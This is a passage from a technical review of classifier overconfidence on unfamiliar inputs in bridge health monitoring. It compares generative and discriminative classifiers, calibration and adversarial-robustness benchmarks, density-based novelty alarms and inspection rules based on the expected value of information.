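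The other, latent-state smoothing, also uses the order of events. It finds the most probable state at each step between two inspections, given the measurements, the repairs and the deterioration probabilities. For example, if both inspections found no damage and nobody repaired the structure in between, it must have been undamaged throughout, because damage never heals by itself in this model.

Both methods worked well in the simulation. The effective class proportions returned to about 25% each, the boundary between significant and critical damage became sharper, and the late decline disappeared. The classifiers also needed substantially fewer inspections. Accuracy rose more slowly per label, but the classifiers received most of their labels early in the campaign, so their decisions over the whole campaign were better.

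On the bridge data, both methods lowered the Gaussian mixture classifier's decision accuracy and f₁ scores and raised the average number of inspections. The early fractional labels heavily favoured the normal state, which probably inflated its estimated proportion and spread. Decision accuracy then dropped sharply over the first few inspections.

Refitting to the fractional labels improved the model in the simulation because each state was Gaussian, so the labels were mostly right. The bridge data are not Gaussian, and the classes overlap and differ greatly in size. There, the classifier's errors became training data for its next version, which made similar errors that appeared better supported. Smoothing did less damage than expectation-maximisation, probably because the order of events gave it some information that did not come from the faulty model.

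Expectation-maximisation sometimes helped on the bridge. The distribution of inspection counts across the 1,000 runs had two peaks, and in the smaller group of runs the classifier needed fewer inspections than the standard version. The runs differed only in the random choice of data, including the initial labels. An owner who started with six labels would not know which group their bridge belonged to.

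These results also help separate sampling bias from overconfidence on outlying inputs. In the simulation, semi-supervised learning largely removed the harm from sampling bias, but there is no reason to think it removed the overconfidence. If expectation-maximisation gave each state in the running example the equivalent of 1,500 labels, the Student-t distributions would be almost Gaussian. The fewest-labels effect would be gone, but the classifier would be just as certain as an ordinary Gaussian one. With equal scales, the odds in favour of "damaged" at x = 10 would be about 36 billion to one.

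Expectation-maximisation could also reinforce a wrong label on an outlying input. In the running example with 3 and 39 labels, the next inspection of another measurement would trigger a refit, in which the classifier would count x = 10 as undamaged with a weight of 99.7%. Without semi-supervised learning, x = 10 would enter the training data as undamaged only if an inspector mislabelled it.

### Outlying inputs in these experiments

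Hughes and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test halves. The bridge was measured about every two hours, so most test measurements from the cold spell would have had close neighbours in the training half. The scores therefore mainly reflect performance on conditions that the training data covered. Hughes and colleagues did not measure any classifier's confidence on a separate set of outlying inputs.

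The order of the bridge data provides a partial test, because the classifiers met new conditions as the year went on. Hughes and colleagues counted how often each training measurement led to an inspection over the 1,000 runs. For both kinds of classifier, the counts rose around measurements 200, 700 and 1,800 of the training half. Since this half contains every second measurement on average, the second rise falls within the cold spell and the third comes soon after the damage began.

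So the Gaussian mixture classifier did trigger inspections when unfamiliar conditions arrived, rather than routinely giving them a confident label. The evidence is limited because some runs had a cold or damaged example among their six initial labels, and because the results are totals across 1,000 runs, which could include many where the classifier missed a change. Still, this is the closest thing to a test of the claim in the published results, and it does not favour one kind of classifier.

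The Gaussian mixture classifier's most visible fault on the bridge was excessive inspection. It queried most often around measurement 1,600 of the training half, when the bridge was undamaged, and repeatedly placed these measurements near the boundary between doing nothing and repairing. The relevance vector machines requested far fewer labels in this period, which accounts for much of their reduction in inspections. According to the claim about outlying inputs, overconfidence should cause missed inspections, but here a lack of confidence caused unnecessary ones. The same classifier can have both faults, but the reduction in inspections is evidence only of the lack of confidence.

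Few measurements were far enough from the training data to make the relevance vector machines highly uncertain. Far from the data, their predictions approach 25% for each state. An inspection would then be worth about 47 with the probable deterioration values, or 34 with the printed ones, which is more than its cost of 30. If the advanced-damage measurements had been that far from the retained training points, each would have led to an inspection until the classifier had enough labels. Few did, so they were probably too close to the incipient-damage measurements to count as outliers.

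The claim therefore rests on the argument about Student-t tails and on maps of the EVPI across the two features of the simulated data. The maps show high EVPI far from the data for the relevance vector machines but not for the Gaussian mixture classifier. High EVPI there means that an outlying measurement would lead to an inspection. Each classifier's maps come from one of the 1,000 runs, and Hughes and colleagues did not report how much the maps varied between runs. The map for the untrained mRVM₁ does not support the claim, because its predictions were uncertain for all inputs.

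In an earlier map from the same group, for the Gaussian mixture classifier on the bridge data, rings of high EVPI surround the two undamaged clusters. Outside the rings, the classifier's confident predictions favour repair, even where there are no data. This agrees with the tail argument, since advanced damage had very few labels. It also suggests that a loose sensor on this bridge would more likely cause an unnecessary repair or closure than a missed inspection of serious damage.

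In the simulation, the classifier could overestimate or underestimate damage, because the undamaged, minor and critical states all had few labels. Hughes and colleagues are most concerned about having too few labels for the benign states. That is possible, but the bridge data contain no example of it.

Even if the maps are typical, they compare only two families of model. The mathematics suggests that the shape of a model's functions has the most effect far from the data, but both versions of the relevance vector machine used the same Gaussian kernel.

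The fixed width of that kernel happens to make the classifier cautious even quite close to its training data. In the group's earlier work, the bridge's frequencies were standardised to unit variance. Suppose the same was done here, and that a retained training point gives one of two states a score advantage of 4. For an input whose four frequencies each differ from that point's by 1.5 standard deviations, with no other retained point nearby, the probability of that state is only 62%. A wider kernel would have kept the classifier confident farther from its data, and the maps might have looked more like those of the Gaussian mixture classifier.

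The existing bridge data would allow a much more direct test. Researchers could remove every cold-weather measurement from training, then record each classifier's confidence on those measurements and the number of inspections it triggers. They could do the same with measurements of the damaged bridge, or shift one frequency to imitate a sensor fault. Adding logistic regression and a relevance vector machine with a wider kernel would show whether any advantage comes from using a discriminative classifier or from the choice of functions.

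### Later work

Research since 2022 has mostly taken risk-based learning in other directions. One extension applies it to regression, where the model predicts a continuous quantity instead of a health state. Such a model has no class probabilities, so it does not have the same form of overconfidence that comes from comparing class densities, but its predictions can still be too certain for other reasons.

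*Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) combines active learning with labelled data from similar structures. This addresses the shortage of labels, which is part of the original problem. It should also reduce the number of unfamiliar conditions, because the classifier starts with examples from other bridges. The paper does not show how the classifier behaves when a measurement is unlike the data from any of the bridges.

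As of October 2026, no other research group appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison, and no published version seems to test the classifiers on conditions deliberately excluded from training.

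## Benchmark experiments on images, text and patient records

Images, text and patient records give researchers far more data for testing classifiers than any bridge does. In these experiments, generative classifiers did better than discriminative ones on some tests and worse on others, depending heavily on what the researchers measured. The results don't show that generative classifiers are generally more overconfident.

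Accuracy under a shift is the share of correct labels when conditions differ between training and testing. A classifier trained on a bridge in summer and tested on it in winter faces such a shift, but every winter measurement still belongs to a known health state. A classifier is well calibrated if its class probabilities match actual frequencies, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Some inputs, such as a reading from a loose sensor, belong to no class, so no label is correct. The useful measure for these inputs is how confident the classifier is, or whether another number can be used to flag them.

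A classifier can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Multiplying all its log-odds by ten would not change its labels or its accuracy, but would raise a class probability of 75% to 99.998%. The shared-covariance Gaussian classifier in the running example is perfectly calibrated for measurements that come from its two states, yet it gives odds of more than 100 billion to one at x = 10.

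### Accuracy when conditions change

The best recent results for generative classifiers concern accuracy under a shift. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on five standard benchmarks. For images, their generative classifier was a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from an image of a given class. To classify a new image, they made several noisy copies, ran the model on them for each class and chose the class with the smallest average error. For text, they used a language model that predicts a comment piece by piece, given its class. The discriminative classifiers were ordinary image and text networks, some with extra training steps to help them cope with shifts.

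These benchmarks contain shortcuts that work in training but fail later. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, a classifier must decide whether a person is blond. Very few of the blond people are men, so it can score well by treating men as not blond. Researchers therefore report its accuracy on the group where it does worst. In Camelyon, the training tissue slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from a fourth.

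The table gives the accuracy of the generative classifier and of the best discriminative method in each column, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Familiar data, discriminative | Familiar data, generative | Shifted data or worst group, discriminative | Shifted data or worst group, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 90.8 | 96.8 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 94.1 | 91.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
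| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 52.1 | 62.8 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers had the highest accuracy under all five shifts, though on CelebA the margin was only half a point. On familiar data they were more accurate in three comparisons and less accurate in two, trailing by almost 11 points on online comments.

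Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to what each classifier has to learn. A discriminative network can fit most of the training examples with the shortcut alone, and then has little left to learn from them. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, including the features that really determine the class. They tested this on the comments with text models of the same size and architecture. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% for the discriminative version and 61.4% for the generative one. Training the discriminative version to model the comments as well, without regard to class, did not help (35.4%), so the benefit came from modelling the text within each class.

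Their simulation is closer to bridge monitoring. They compared logistic regression with the shared-covariance Gaussian classifier on two classes, using one reliable feature, one shortcut that agrees with the class 90% of the time and 1,024 noise features. The Gaussian classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. On a bridge, the reliable feature might be a frequency that damage lowers. Temperature could act as the shortcut if most of the "damaged" labels came from one cold month.

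However, the class centres on the reliable feature were about 13 standard deviations apart. When Li and colleagues widened the spread within each class so that the centres were only 3.3 standard deviations apart, the Gaussian classifier did consistently worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. The running example is much closer to this second setting, with centres three standard deviations apart. A bridge model with four features also has far less noise to overfit than one with 1,026.

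These experiments did not test confidence on outlying inputs. Every test image and comment belonged to one of the trained classes, and the comparison counted only whether the most probable label was right. The simulation shows that ignoring a shortcut does not prevent overconfidence. The Gaussian classifier that ignored the shortcut still approaches certainty far from the data, as logistic regression does. A bridge owner's classifier could correctly ignore temperature and still label readings from a loose sensor with near certainty.

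### Calibration with many labels

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, measured calibration on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier work on generative classifiers had mostly used small, simple images. Their classifier is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers. It models each class of converted images as a Gaussian with its own centre and a fixed covariance shared by all classes. A training setting, β, controls the balance between modelling the images accurately (low values) and separating the classes (high values). The researchers compared this classifier with ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network with a similar layout.

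The most relevant measure covers predictions made with at least 99.7% confidence, of which no more than 0.3% should be wrong. The generative classifiers got 1.2% to 1.5% of these wrong, depending on β, and ResNet-50, a discriminative classifier, got 2.0% wrong. So both kinds were overconfident on ordinary photographs, and ResNet-50 was worse. The generative classifiers were less accurate overall, at 67.3% to 76.3%, against 77.4% for ResNet-50.

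More than half of the improvement in calibration did not come from modelling the images. At the highest value of β, the training objective is essentially the same as for ResNet-50, but the error rate among confident predictions had already fallen from 2.0% to 1.5%. Mackowiak and colleagues suspect that this is because the model arranges the classes as Gaussians. Similar classes, such as two kinds of cat, have centres close together, so the classifier is bound to be unsure between them. As with the relevance vector machine, the form of the model may matter more than whether it is generative.

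The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a generative classifier must be badly calibrated. But it can't show how well calibrated a bridge classifier would be, because a photograph collection has many labels for every class, while a bridge may have only six labels in total.

### Calibration with few labels

Researchers have long recommended generative classifiers for small training sets. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Ng and Jordan's 2001 comparison of naive Bayes, a generative classifier, with logistic regression, a discriminative one. Ng and Jordan found that naive Bayes learns faster, but logistic regression has a lower error rate once it has enough data. Their analysis depends heavily on linearity and independence assumptions, and Xue and Titterington challenged the findings in 2008.

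The recommendation applies less well to a bridge if the generative classifier is a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which, unlike naive Bayes, has to fit covariances between features. With four features, it has 14 parameters per health state: four means, four variances and six covariances. Without a strong prior, it must therefore estimate 56 parameters for four states, while logistic regression needs only 15.

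The older comparison also concerns error rates, which don't show whether the class probabilities are right. Kasa and colleagues measured both error rates and the quality of the probabilities. In 2,835 experiments, they trained text classifiers of three sizes from scratch on nine datasets, using between 128 and 4,096 examples as well as the full data. The discriminative classifier was an encoder, a network that reads the whole text and outputs class probabilities. The generative ones included an autoregressive model, which predicts the text in order given the class, and a diffusion model for text. They classed a masked language model, which fills in missing words, as "pseudo-generative".

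With the largest networks, the autoregressive and diffusion models were more accurate than the encoder when there were few training examples, but their advantage shrank as more were added. With the smallest networks, every method was close to random guessing on little data, and only the encoder improved with more. Therefore, only some generative models learned faster than the encoder, and only at some network sizes.

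On SST-5, a set of film reviews in five grades from very negative to very positive, the large encoder was well calibrated at every sample size. The masked language model was similarly well calibrated only with plenty of data. The diffusion model, as Kasa and colleagues used it, gave yes-or-no outputs instead of class probabilities, so its calibration could not be assessed. When labels were scarce, the more accurate classifiers did not have the most trustworthy probabilities. This supports the general worry behind the 2022 bridge study, because an inspection rule uses the probabilities as well as the label.

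The support is limited, though. A classifier that has learned nothing and gives every review the overall share of each grade as its probabilities is also well calibrated, so the encoder's result with 128 examples doesn't show that its probabilities were informative. The smallest training set had more than ten times as many examples as the 12 labels in the bridge group's simulation. All the test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, and Kasa and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold when the data shift.

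### Confident errors on altered images

Mackowiak and colleagues also tested their ImageNet classifiers on altered images, which is more relevant to the claim about outlying inputs. The results went in opposite directions for two kinds of alteration.

In an adversarial attack, a program searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong class. On 200 test images, the changes needed to fool the generative classifiers were about twice as large as those needed to fool ResNet-50. But once the attack succeeded, the versions with the two lowest values of β were 100% confident in the wrong class, even when the attack only had to put that class slightly ahead. On ordinary photographs, those two versions had made the fewest errors among their confident predictions. Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers seem more vulnerable in this respect.

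The classes in the converted space are Gaussians with a shared covariance, so, as in the running example, confidence keeps rising as an input moves past the centre of a class and away from the others. Mackowiak and colleagues point out that the inputs closest to the class centre do not necessarily get the highest confidence. When they made the attack maximise the classifier's confidence, it reached the maximum only with inputs far outside the original distribution.

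Their other test used 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. The generative classifiers made more errors than ResNet-50 on these images, so this test did not show the advantage under a shift that Li and colleagues later reported. The generative classifiers also became less certain on corrupted images. Their entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes, rose by 1.58 to 1.81, compared with 1.51 for ResNet-50.

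The two results are compatible if blur and snow mostly move an image into the region between classes, while an attack pushes it out beyond one of them. In the running example, the Gaussian classifier becomes less certain when a measurement drifts from 3 to 1.5 and more certain when it drifts from 3 to 10. The same formula and geometry apply to a bridge, but the attack results don't show how often this would cause trouble there, because attacks are deliberately chosen to be the worst possible inputs, unlike the errors of a loose sensor. The corrupted and attacked photographs also still showed objects from the 1,000 classes, so these tests did not cover inputs that belong to no class.

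### Unfamiliar images with higher densities

When a generative classifier gives an unfamiliar input a confident label, a low input density, p(x), might still show that the input is unfamiliar. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that deep generative models could give unfamiliar images higher densities than the images they had learned from, although many researchers had expected these models to detect unfamiliar inputs well.

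Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. They trained one version on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They trained another on FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table shows their results in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one pixel value and a lower number means a higher density.

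| Training images | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Each colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so small differences per dimension add up to a large one. The average gap between animals and house numbers totals about 3,300 bits, which means the typical density of a house number was roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher. An alarm for low densities would have flagged the animals before the house numbers.

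The same effect occurred with two other kinds of generative model, and with Glow models trained on faces or on ImageNet. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. An image of a single uniform colour had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension. A model trained on house numbers gave the animal photographs lower densities, so the effect did not work in reverse.

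Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to means and variances. If unfamiliar data q and training data p have the same mean, the difference in their average log-density under the model is approximately

½ tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p)].

Here Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H contains the second derivatives of the model's log-density. Around a peak those derivatives are negative, so less varied data get a higher average density. The pixel values of house numbers have nearly the same means as those of CIFAR-10 images but smaller variances (about 50, 53 and 54 in the three colour channels, compared with 62, 59 and 68). The paper shows that, for a simplified version of Glow, the approximation predicts higher densities for house numbers whatever the fitted parameters, which would explain why averaging several models didn't help.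 Making an image greyer also raised its density.

A Gaussian example shows how much of this applies to four features. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian with D independent features, and the unfamiliar data have the same mean but 80% of the variance. The average log-density is then 0.1D higher for unfamiliar data than for familiar data, whose log-density has a standard deviation of √(D/2).

| Number of features | Average advantage of the unfamiliar data | Ordinary variation among familiar data |
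|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 3,072 | 307 | 39 |

With thousands of features, nearly all the unfamiliar inputs have a higher density than the familiar ones, but with four the difference is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. A Gaussian bridge model would therefore not repeat the failure seen on images, and it reliably gives a low density to measurements far outside the data. Density would still not help to detect an unfamiliar measurement in the middle of the data. For example, if a fault made the software report the same average frequencies every time, each report would have a very high density, as a uniformly coloured image does in the image experiments.

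### Explanations and repairs since 2018

The models in the 2018 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since image researchers have largely moved to diffusion models. The explanation of their results remains more relevant because it concerns what a density over thousands of pixels measures.

Mackowiak and colleagues found that, in their classifiers that concentrated on modelling the images, each output responded mainly to a patch about 64 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. They suggest that local detail matters more than large-scale structure for estimating the density. If so, a picture with smooth, predictable texture can have a high density whatever it shows.

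In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen, Grathwohl and colleagues (2019) studied generative classifiers, which estimate a separate density for each class. They proved that even a nearly perfect one can't be guaranteed to reject adversarial inputs with high probability. In their experiments, the models were robust on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10 photographs. To investigate the difference, the researchers placed the digits on photographic backgrounds, which made the images hard to model but left the digits easy to classify.

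Fetaya and colleagues also identified several problems with maximum likelihood, the usual way of training these models. This training may neglect the classes because they contribute so little to the likelihood. At the 3.46 bits per dimension in Nalisnick's results, describing a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,600 bits, and knowing which of the ten classes it belongs to saves at most 3.3 bits, or 0.03%. A model could therefore ignore the class and achieve almost the same likelihood. Mackowiak and colleagues report that such training usually leads to poor classification, and they introduced β to give the classes more weight. The problem should be mild for a bridge with four features, because differences between health states make up a much larger share of what the model has to fit.

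The simplest repair treats unusually high densities as suspicious, as well as unusually low ones. Other repairs compare the densities from several models or show the model examples of outliers during training. Mackowiak and colleagues used the two-sided version and measured how well it separated corrupted photographs from clean ones, with 100 for perfect separation and 50 for guessing. The version with β = 2, their best compromise between detection and classification, averaged 74. It scored about 95 for random noise and 97 for fog, but only 31 for snow, which means that snowy pictures generally looked more typical than clean ones. The repair helps with some inputs, but an engineer would have to know in advance which ones matter.

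### Unfamiliar patients

Patient records resemble bridge data more than photographs do. Each record is a row of measurements and categories, and the unfamiliar cases are patients a hospital could actually see. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested a wide range of methods for estimating uncertainty on real medical data, using clinically relevant groups of patients who differed from those in the training data. Almost all the methods failed to identify the unfamiliar patients convincingly, which partly contradicts earlier findings.

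This failure is too general to favor either kind of classifier, but it casts doubt on whether a bridge owner could solve the problem by choosing a standard method from the machine-learning literature. Realistic groups of unfamiliar patients probably overlap with familiar ones on most measurements, and a bridge's measurements in its first hard frost likely overlap with its earlier ones too. A relevance vector machine's class probabilities are guaranteed to become equal only far from the training data, so the guarantee would not necessarily help in these cases.

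Ulmer and Cinà (2020) use theory and experiments in *Know Your Limits* to argue that uncertainty estimates from ReLU classifiers do not reliably detect outlying inputs. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. But each ReLU network becomes nearly certain far from its training data, so the networks disagree only if they predict different classes. If all five networks in an ensemble predict "undamaged" with 99.9% confidence, their average confidence is also 99.9% and their disagreement is almost zero. This is a reason not to replace a Gaussian bridge classifier with an ordinary neural network. The argument doesn't apply to the relevance vector machine, whose functions fade to zero far from the training data.

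### Measuring how easily a label would change

The most useful recent experiments for small datasets look for a better measure of a generative classifier's reliability than its confidence, rather than comparing generative with discriminative classifiers. Detavernier and De Bock, of Ghent University, measure how much a fitted model could change before its label for a given input changed. They call this robustness quantification.

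Suppose a share ε of the fitted distribution is wrong and could be replaced by any other distribution. The robustness of a label is the smallest ε for which some replacement would change it. If the whole joint distribution of features and classes can change in this way, the answer has a simple form:

robustness = Δ / (1 + Δ), where Δ = p(x, y = first choice) − p(x, y = second choice).

These are joint probabilities, so the input density p(x) doesn't cancel as it does in Bayes' rule. In the invented example from the beginning, suppose the two states are equally common and the densities are probabilities of discrete readings. At the everyday measurement, the densities are 0.2 and 0.002, so Δ is 0.099 and the robustness is 0.09. At the bizarre measurement, the class probability is still 0.99, but the robustness is only about 10⁻³¹, so almost any error in the model could change the label.

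This is the global version of the measure. In the local version, the changes apply to the separate parts of the model, such as the distribution of one feature within one class, and the model's structure stays the same.

*Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) tested both versions with naive Bayes classifiers on 14 small public datasets about subjects such as credit, heart disease and school results. Each measure ranked the predictions from least to most reliable, and its score was the average accuracy of those that remained as predictions were removed in that order. A measure scores well if it puts the wrong predictions first. Neither robustness nor the usual measures of uncertainty did best overall, but a ranking that combined them was usually the best or a close second. On breast cancer data, for example, uncertainty scored 0.9968, global robustness 0.9961 and the combination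 0.9978.

The follow-up, *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026), added generative forests, which are related to random forests but model the joint distribution. It also included a harder test with only 50 training cases, whose feature values each had a 20% chance of being corrupted. The datasets had 148 to 3,000 cases and 7 to 29 features. The table shows how often local robustness scored best among eight measures, and how often it beat the classifier's own confidence.

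| Classifier and training data | Best of eight measures | Better than confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, standard training data | 6 of 14 datasets | 8 of 14 |
| Generative forest, standard training data | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 cases with corrupted features | 9 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

When a generative forest predicted whether students would pass mathematics, confidence scored 0.777 and local robustness scored 0.962. Local robustness outperformed confidence more often when naive Bayes had few training cases and poor data, as is usual in structural monitoring. This is good evidence that a fitted generative classifier contains information about reliability that its class probability leaves out.

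Global robustness did much worse, even though it depends most directly on the input density. On a heart-scan dataset with 22 features, it scored 0.574 with naive Bayes, compared with 0.946 for confidence. The joint probability of so many features probably varies mainly for reasons unrelated to the class, much as the density of a photograph depends mainly on its texture. Global robustness might do better with four features, but the experiments didn't include a model that small.

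Combining the measures also requires choosing weights, which is difficult in practice. Detavernier and De Bock learned the weights from the training data. For one of the student datasets, they put all the weight on uncertainty when the best choice would have put almost all of it on robustness. That dataset had several hundred labelled cases, so an engineer with six labels could not expect to choose the weights well.

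Every test case in these experiments belonged to a trained class, so the scores show how well each measure detects wrong labels, not how it responds to a broken sensor. The features were also discrete, whereas natural frequencies are continuous, so an engineer would have to sort frequencies into ranges to apply the published formulas directly. If the last range in the running example covered everything from x = 5 upwards, the classifier would treat a reading of 10 the same as a reading of 5, which is only two standard deviations from the centre of the damaged state.

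## Tests of safeguards for unfamiliar inputs

A generative classifier can also provide the input density p(x), which an engineer can use as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs even though it cancels out of the class probabilities. In the running example with 3 and 39 labels, the Student-t classifier gives "undamaged" a probability of 99.7% at x = 10, but the density there is about 36,500 times lower than at the centre of the damaged state. How much the alarm helps depends on the threshold the engineer sets and on what the owner does when the alarm goes off.

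### Setting a threshold

The usual method starts from a false-alarm rate α, the share of familiar measurements that the engineer is willing to flag by mistake. The threshold t is the density that satisfies

P(p(x) < t) = α

when x comes from familiar conditions. The engineer can estimate t by simulating measurements from the fitted model, or by ranking the densities of real measurements left out of the training.

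For α = 1%, the fitted model in the running example gives a density threshold of about 0.008, which flags everything below x = −1.8 or above x = 5.9. The density at x = 10 is about 800 times lower than this threshold, so the alarm would flag that input even at a false-alarm rate of one in 20,000.

A density threshold would not catch an unfamiliar condition that produces a familiar value. If a hard frost shifted a healthy bridge's value to x = 5, the density would be 0.05, well above the threshold. The classifier would give "damaged" a probability of 99.5%, and the owner would pay for a needless repair.

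The real false-alarm rate can also differ from the chosen one, because p(x) includes the class proportions. In this example the proportions come from the labels, so the sampling bias that distorts the class probabilities also distorts the alarm. "Undamaged" has a weight of only 9%, which lowers p(x) around the undamaged state. If the bridge is undamaged all year and its measurements have a spread of 1, the alarm flags about 4% of them instead of the chosen 1%.

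Real measurements avoid some of this. If the engineer flags any input with a lower density than all n held-out measurements, the expected false-alarm rate is 1/(n + 1). The rate is 25% with three held-out measurements and 1% with 99. These measurements need no labels, and a sensor on a bridge that takes one every two hours produces 99 in about eight days. But eight days in June include no frost, and an unlabelled set may already contain readings from a damaged bridge or a faulty sensor. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) treats clean and possibly contaminated training data as separate problems, and lists choosing a threshold among the field's basic difficulties.

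Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. Over the year of Z24 data, it would give about 39 false alarms. Hughes and colleagues assumed a cost of 30 per inspection for that bridge, so inspecting after every false alarm would cost about 1,180, more than the loss of about 900 from leaving advanced damage alone once. The total could be lower because one cold night affects several measurements, so alarms would tend to cluster, and a single inspection could cover a cluster. A rate of 0.1% would cost much less, but setting it by ranking takes 999 held-out measurements.

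### Distance rejection, few labels and many features

Distance rejection leaves the class proportions out. The engineer flags a measurement if it lies too far from every class centre, measuring each distance d in units of that class's scale. For a Student-t predictive distribution with ν degrees of freedom and D features, d²/D follows a standard F distribution with D and ν degrees of freedom, so the cut-off for a given false-alarm rate is easy to look up. With the prior that Bull and colleagues used in 2019, ν is the number of labels plus one, and the cut-offs for 1% are:

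| Labels for the state | One feature | Four features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 39 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 | 3.6 |

In the running example, a measurement at x = 10 is 10 units from the undamaged centre and 7 from the damaged one. These distances exceed their respective cut-offs of 4.6 and 2.7, so the rule flags the measurement.

The rule can fail with four features. Suppose a measurement lies 7.5 units from an undamaged state with 3 labels and 7 units from a damaged state with 39 labels. The classifier gives "undamaged" a probability of 99.2%, and the rule doesn't flag the measurement because 7.5 is within the undamaged cut-off of 8.0. The heavy tail that makes the classifier overconfident also widens the region that counts as familiar. A 1% threshold on p(x) would flag this measurement, but only because p(x) gives the undamaged state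 so little weight.

Distance rejection can miss more faults as features are added, even with unlimited labels. Suppose the features are independent and a fault shifts one of them by five standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, distance rejection catches the fault 99% of the time with one feature and about 96% with four, but only about a quarter of the time with 100, because ordinary variation in the other 99 hides the shift. Deep image models can do even worse, because they sometimes assign higher densities to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones.

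### Inspecting improbable measurements

Bull and colleagues used low density as one of two criteria for choosing inspections. Measurements arrived in batches, and the algorithm could select two per batch for labelling. It chose the one with the highest entropy, where the classifier was least sure of the class, and the one with the lowest density, p(x). The classifier started with a single class, normal operation, and added a class whenever an inspection revealed a new condition.

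The two requests cover different cases. The Student-t classifier's class probabilities at x = 10 have an entropy close to zero, so only the low-density request could pick that measurement. *A probabilistic framework for online structural health monitoring* (Bull, Worden and Rogers, 2019), a companion paper on worn cutting tools, argues that new conditions are unlikely to appear between existing classes, where entropy is high. It replaces p(x) with the largest class density, which removes the class proportions and the extra false alarms they cause.

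The main experiments compared this scheme with two randomly chosen labels per batch, over 50 runs for each batch size. The score was an average f₁ that weighted every class equally.

| Data | Features | Classes | Result compared with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z24 bridge | 4 | 3 | Better at every budget, with some early dips at 1 label in 12 |
| Cutting tool | 20 | 10 | Slightly better, mainly at 1 in 12 |
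| Wing of a Gnat aircraft | 9 | 10 | Better at 1 in 4 to 1 in 8, worse at 1 in 12 |

On the cutting tool, the scheme's score also dropped less when a new stage of wear began. Bull and colleagues think the low-density requests revealed the new classes sooner. On the wing, where the experimenters had removed inspection panels to imitate damage, they suggest the model had too few labels to choose its requests well. This is discouraging for bridges. A road bridge typically gets one inspection every two or three years, while even the lowest budget on Z24, 1 label in 24, amounted to about 80 inspections in the year, and both methods scored particularly low at that budget.

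The experiments support the mixture of requests but not an alarm based on low density. They never tested low-density requests alone, and there was no density threshold, so the algorithm requested a label for the least probable measurement in every batch, even when nothing unusual had happened. It could also request labels for old measurements, but Bull and colleagues concede that an engineer may not be able to provide these in practice, because the structure may have changed by the time the engineer arrives.

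### Adding an alarm to the EVPI rule

The rule based only on the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) doesn't use p(x), so it triggers no inspection at x = 10. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that risk-based requests are also more prone to sampling bias than information-based ones, because valuable measurements are often only a subset of the informative ones. However, the EVPI rule saves the owner from paying for inspections of strange measurements that affect no decision, which the 2019 scheme would require.

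An owner could combine the two and inspect when either the EVPI exceeds the cost of inspection or the density falls below a threshold. The 2019 experiments predate the EVPI rule, so they can't show whether the combination is worth the extra inspections.

Random inspections are another option. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* rescales entropy to between zero and one and uses it to decide whether to request a label. The chance of a request is never zero, which the paper describes as some protection against sampling bias. This protection is weak if the classifier is overconfident. If the rescaled entropy is itself the chance of a request, the Student-t classifier would trigger an inspection for about one measurement in 37 at x = 10, and for fewer than one in 100 billion at x = 20. A fixed minimum chance of inspection for every measurement would avoid this problem.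 The paper's method also includes uncertainty about how well data from other structures carry over, which should raise the entropy and make such extreme confidence less likely.

### A class for everything else

Instead of adding an alarm, the engineer can repair the class probabilities. Meinke and Hein combine the classifier with their background distribution for "everything else" as follows:

p(y = k | x) = [p(y = k | x, in) p(x | in) + (λ/M) p(x | out)] / [p(x | in) + λ p(x | out)].

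Here "in" means familiar data, "out" means everything else, M is the number of classes and λ is the prior odds of "out". The background moves the class probabilities towards 1/M without changing their order, so the method can lower confidence in a wrong label but can't correct the label.

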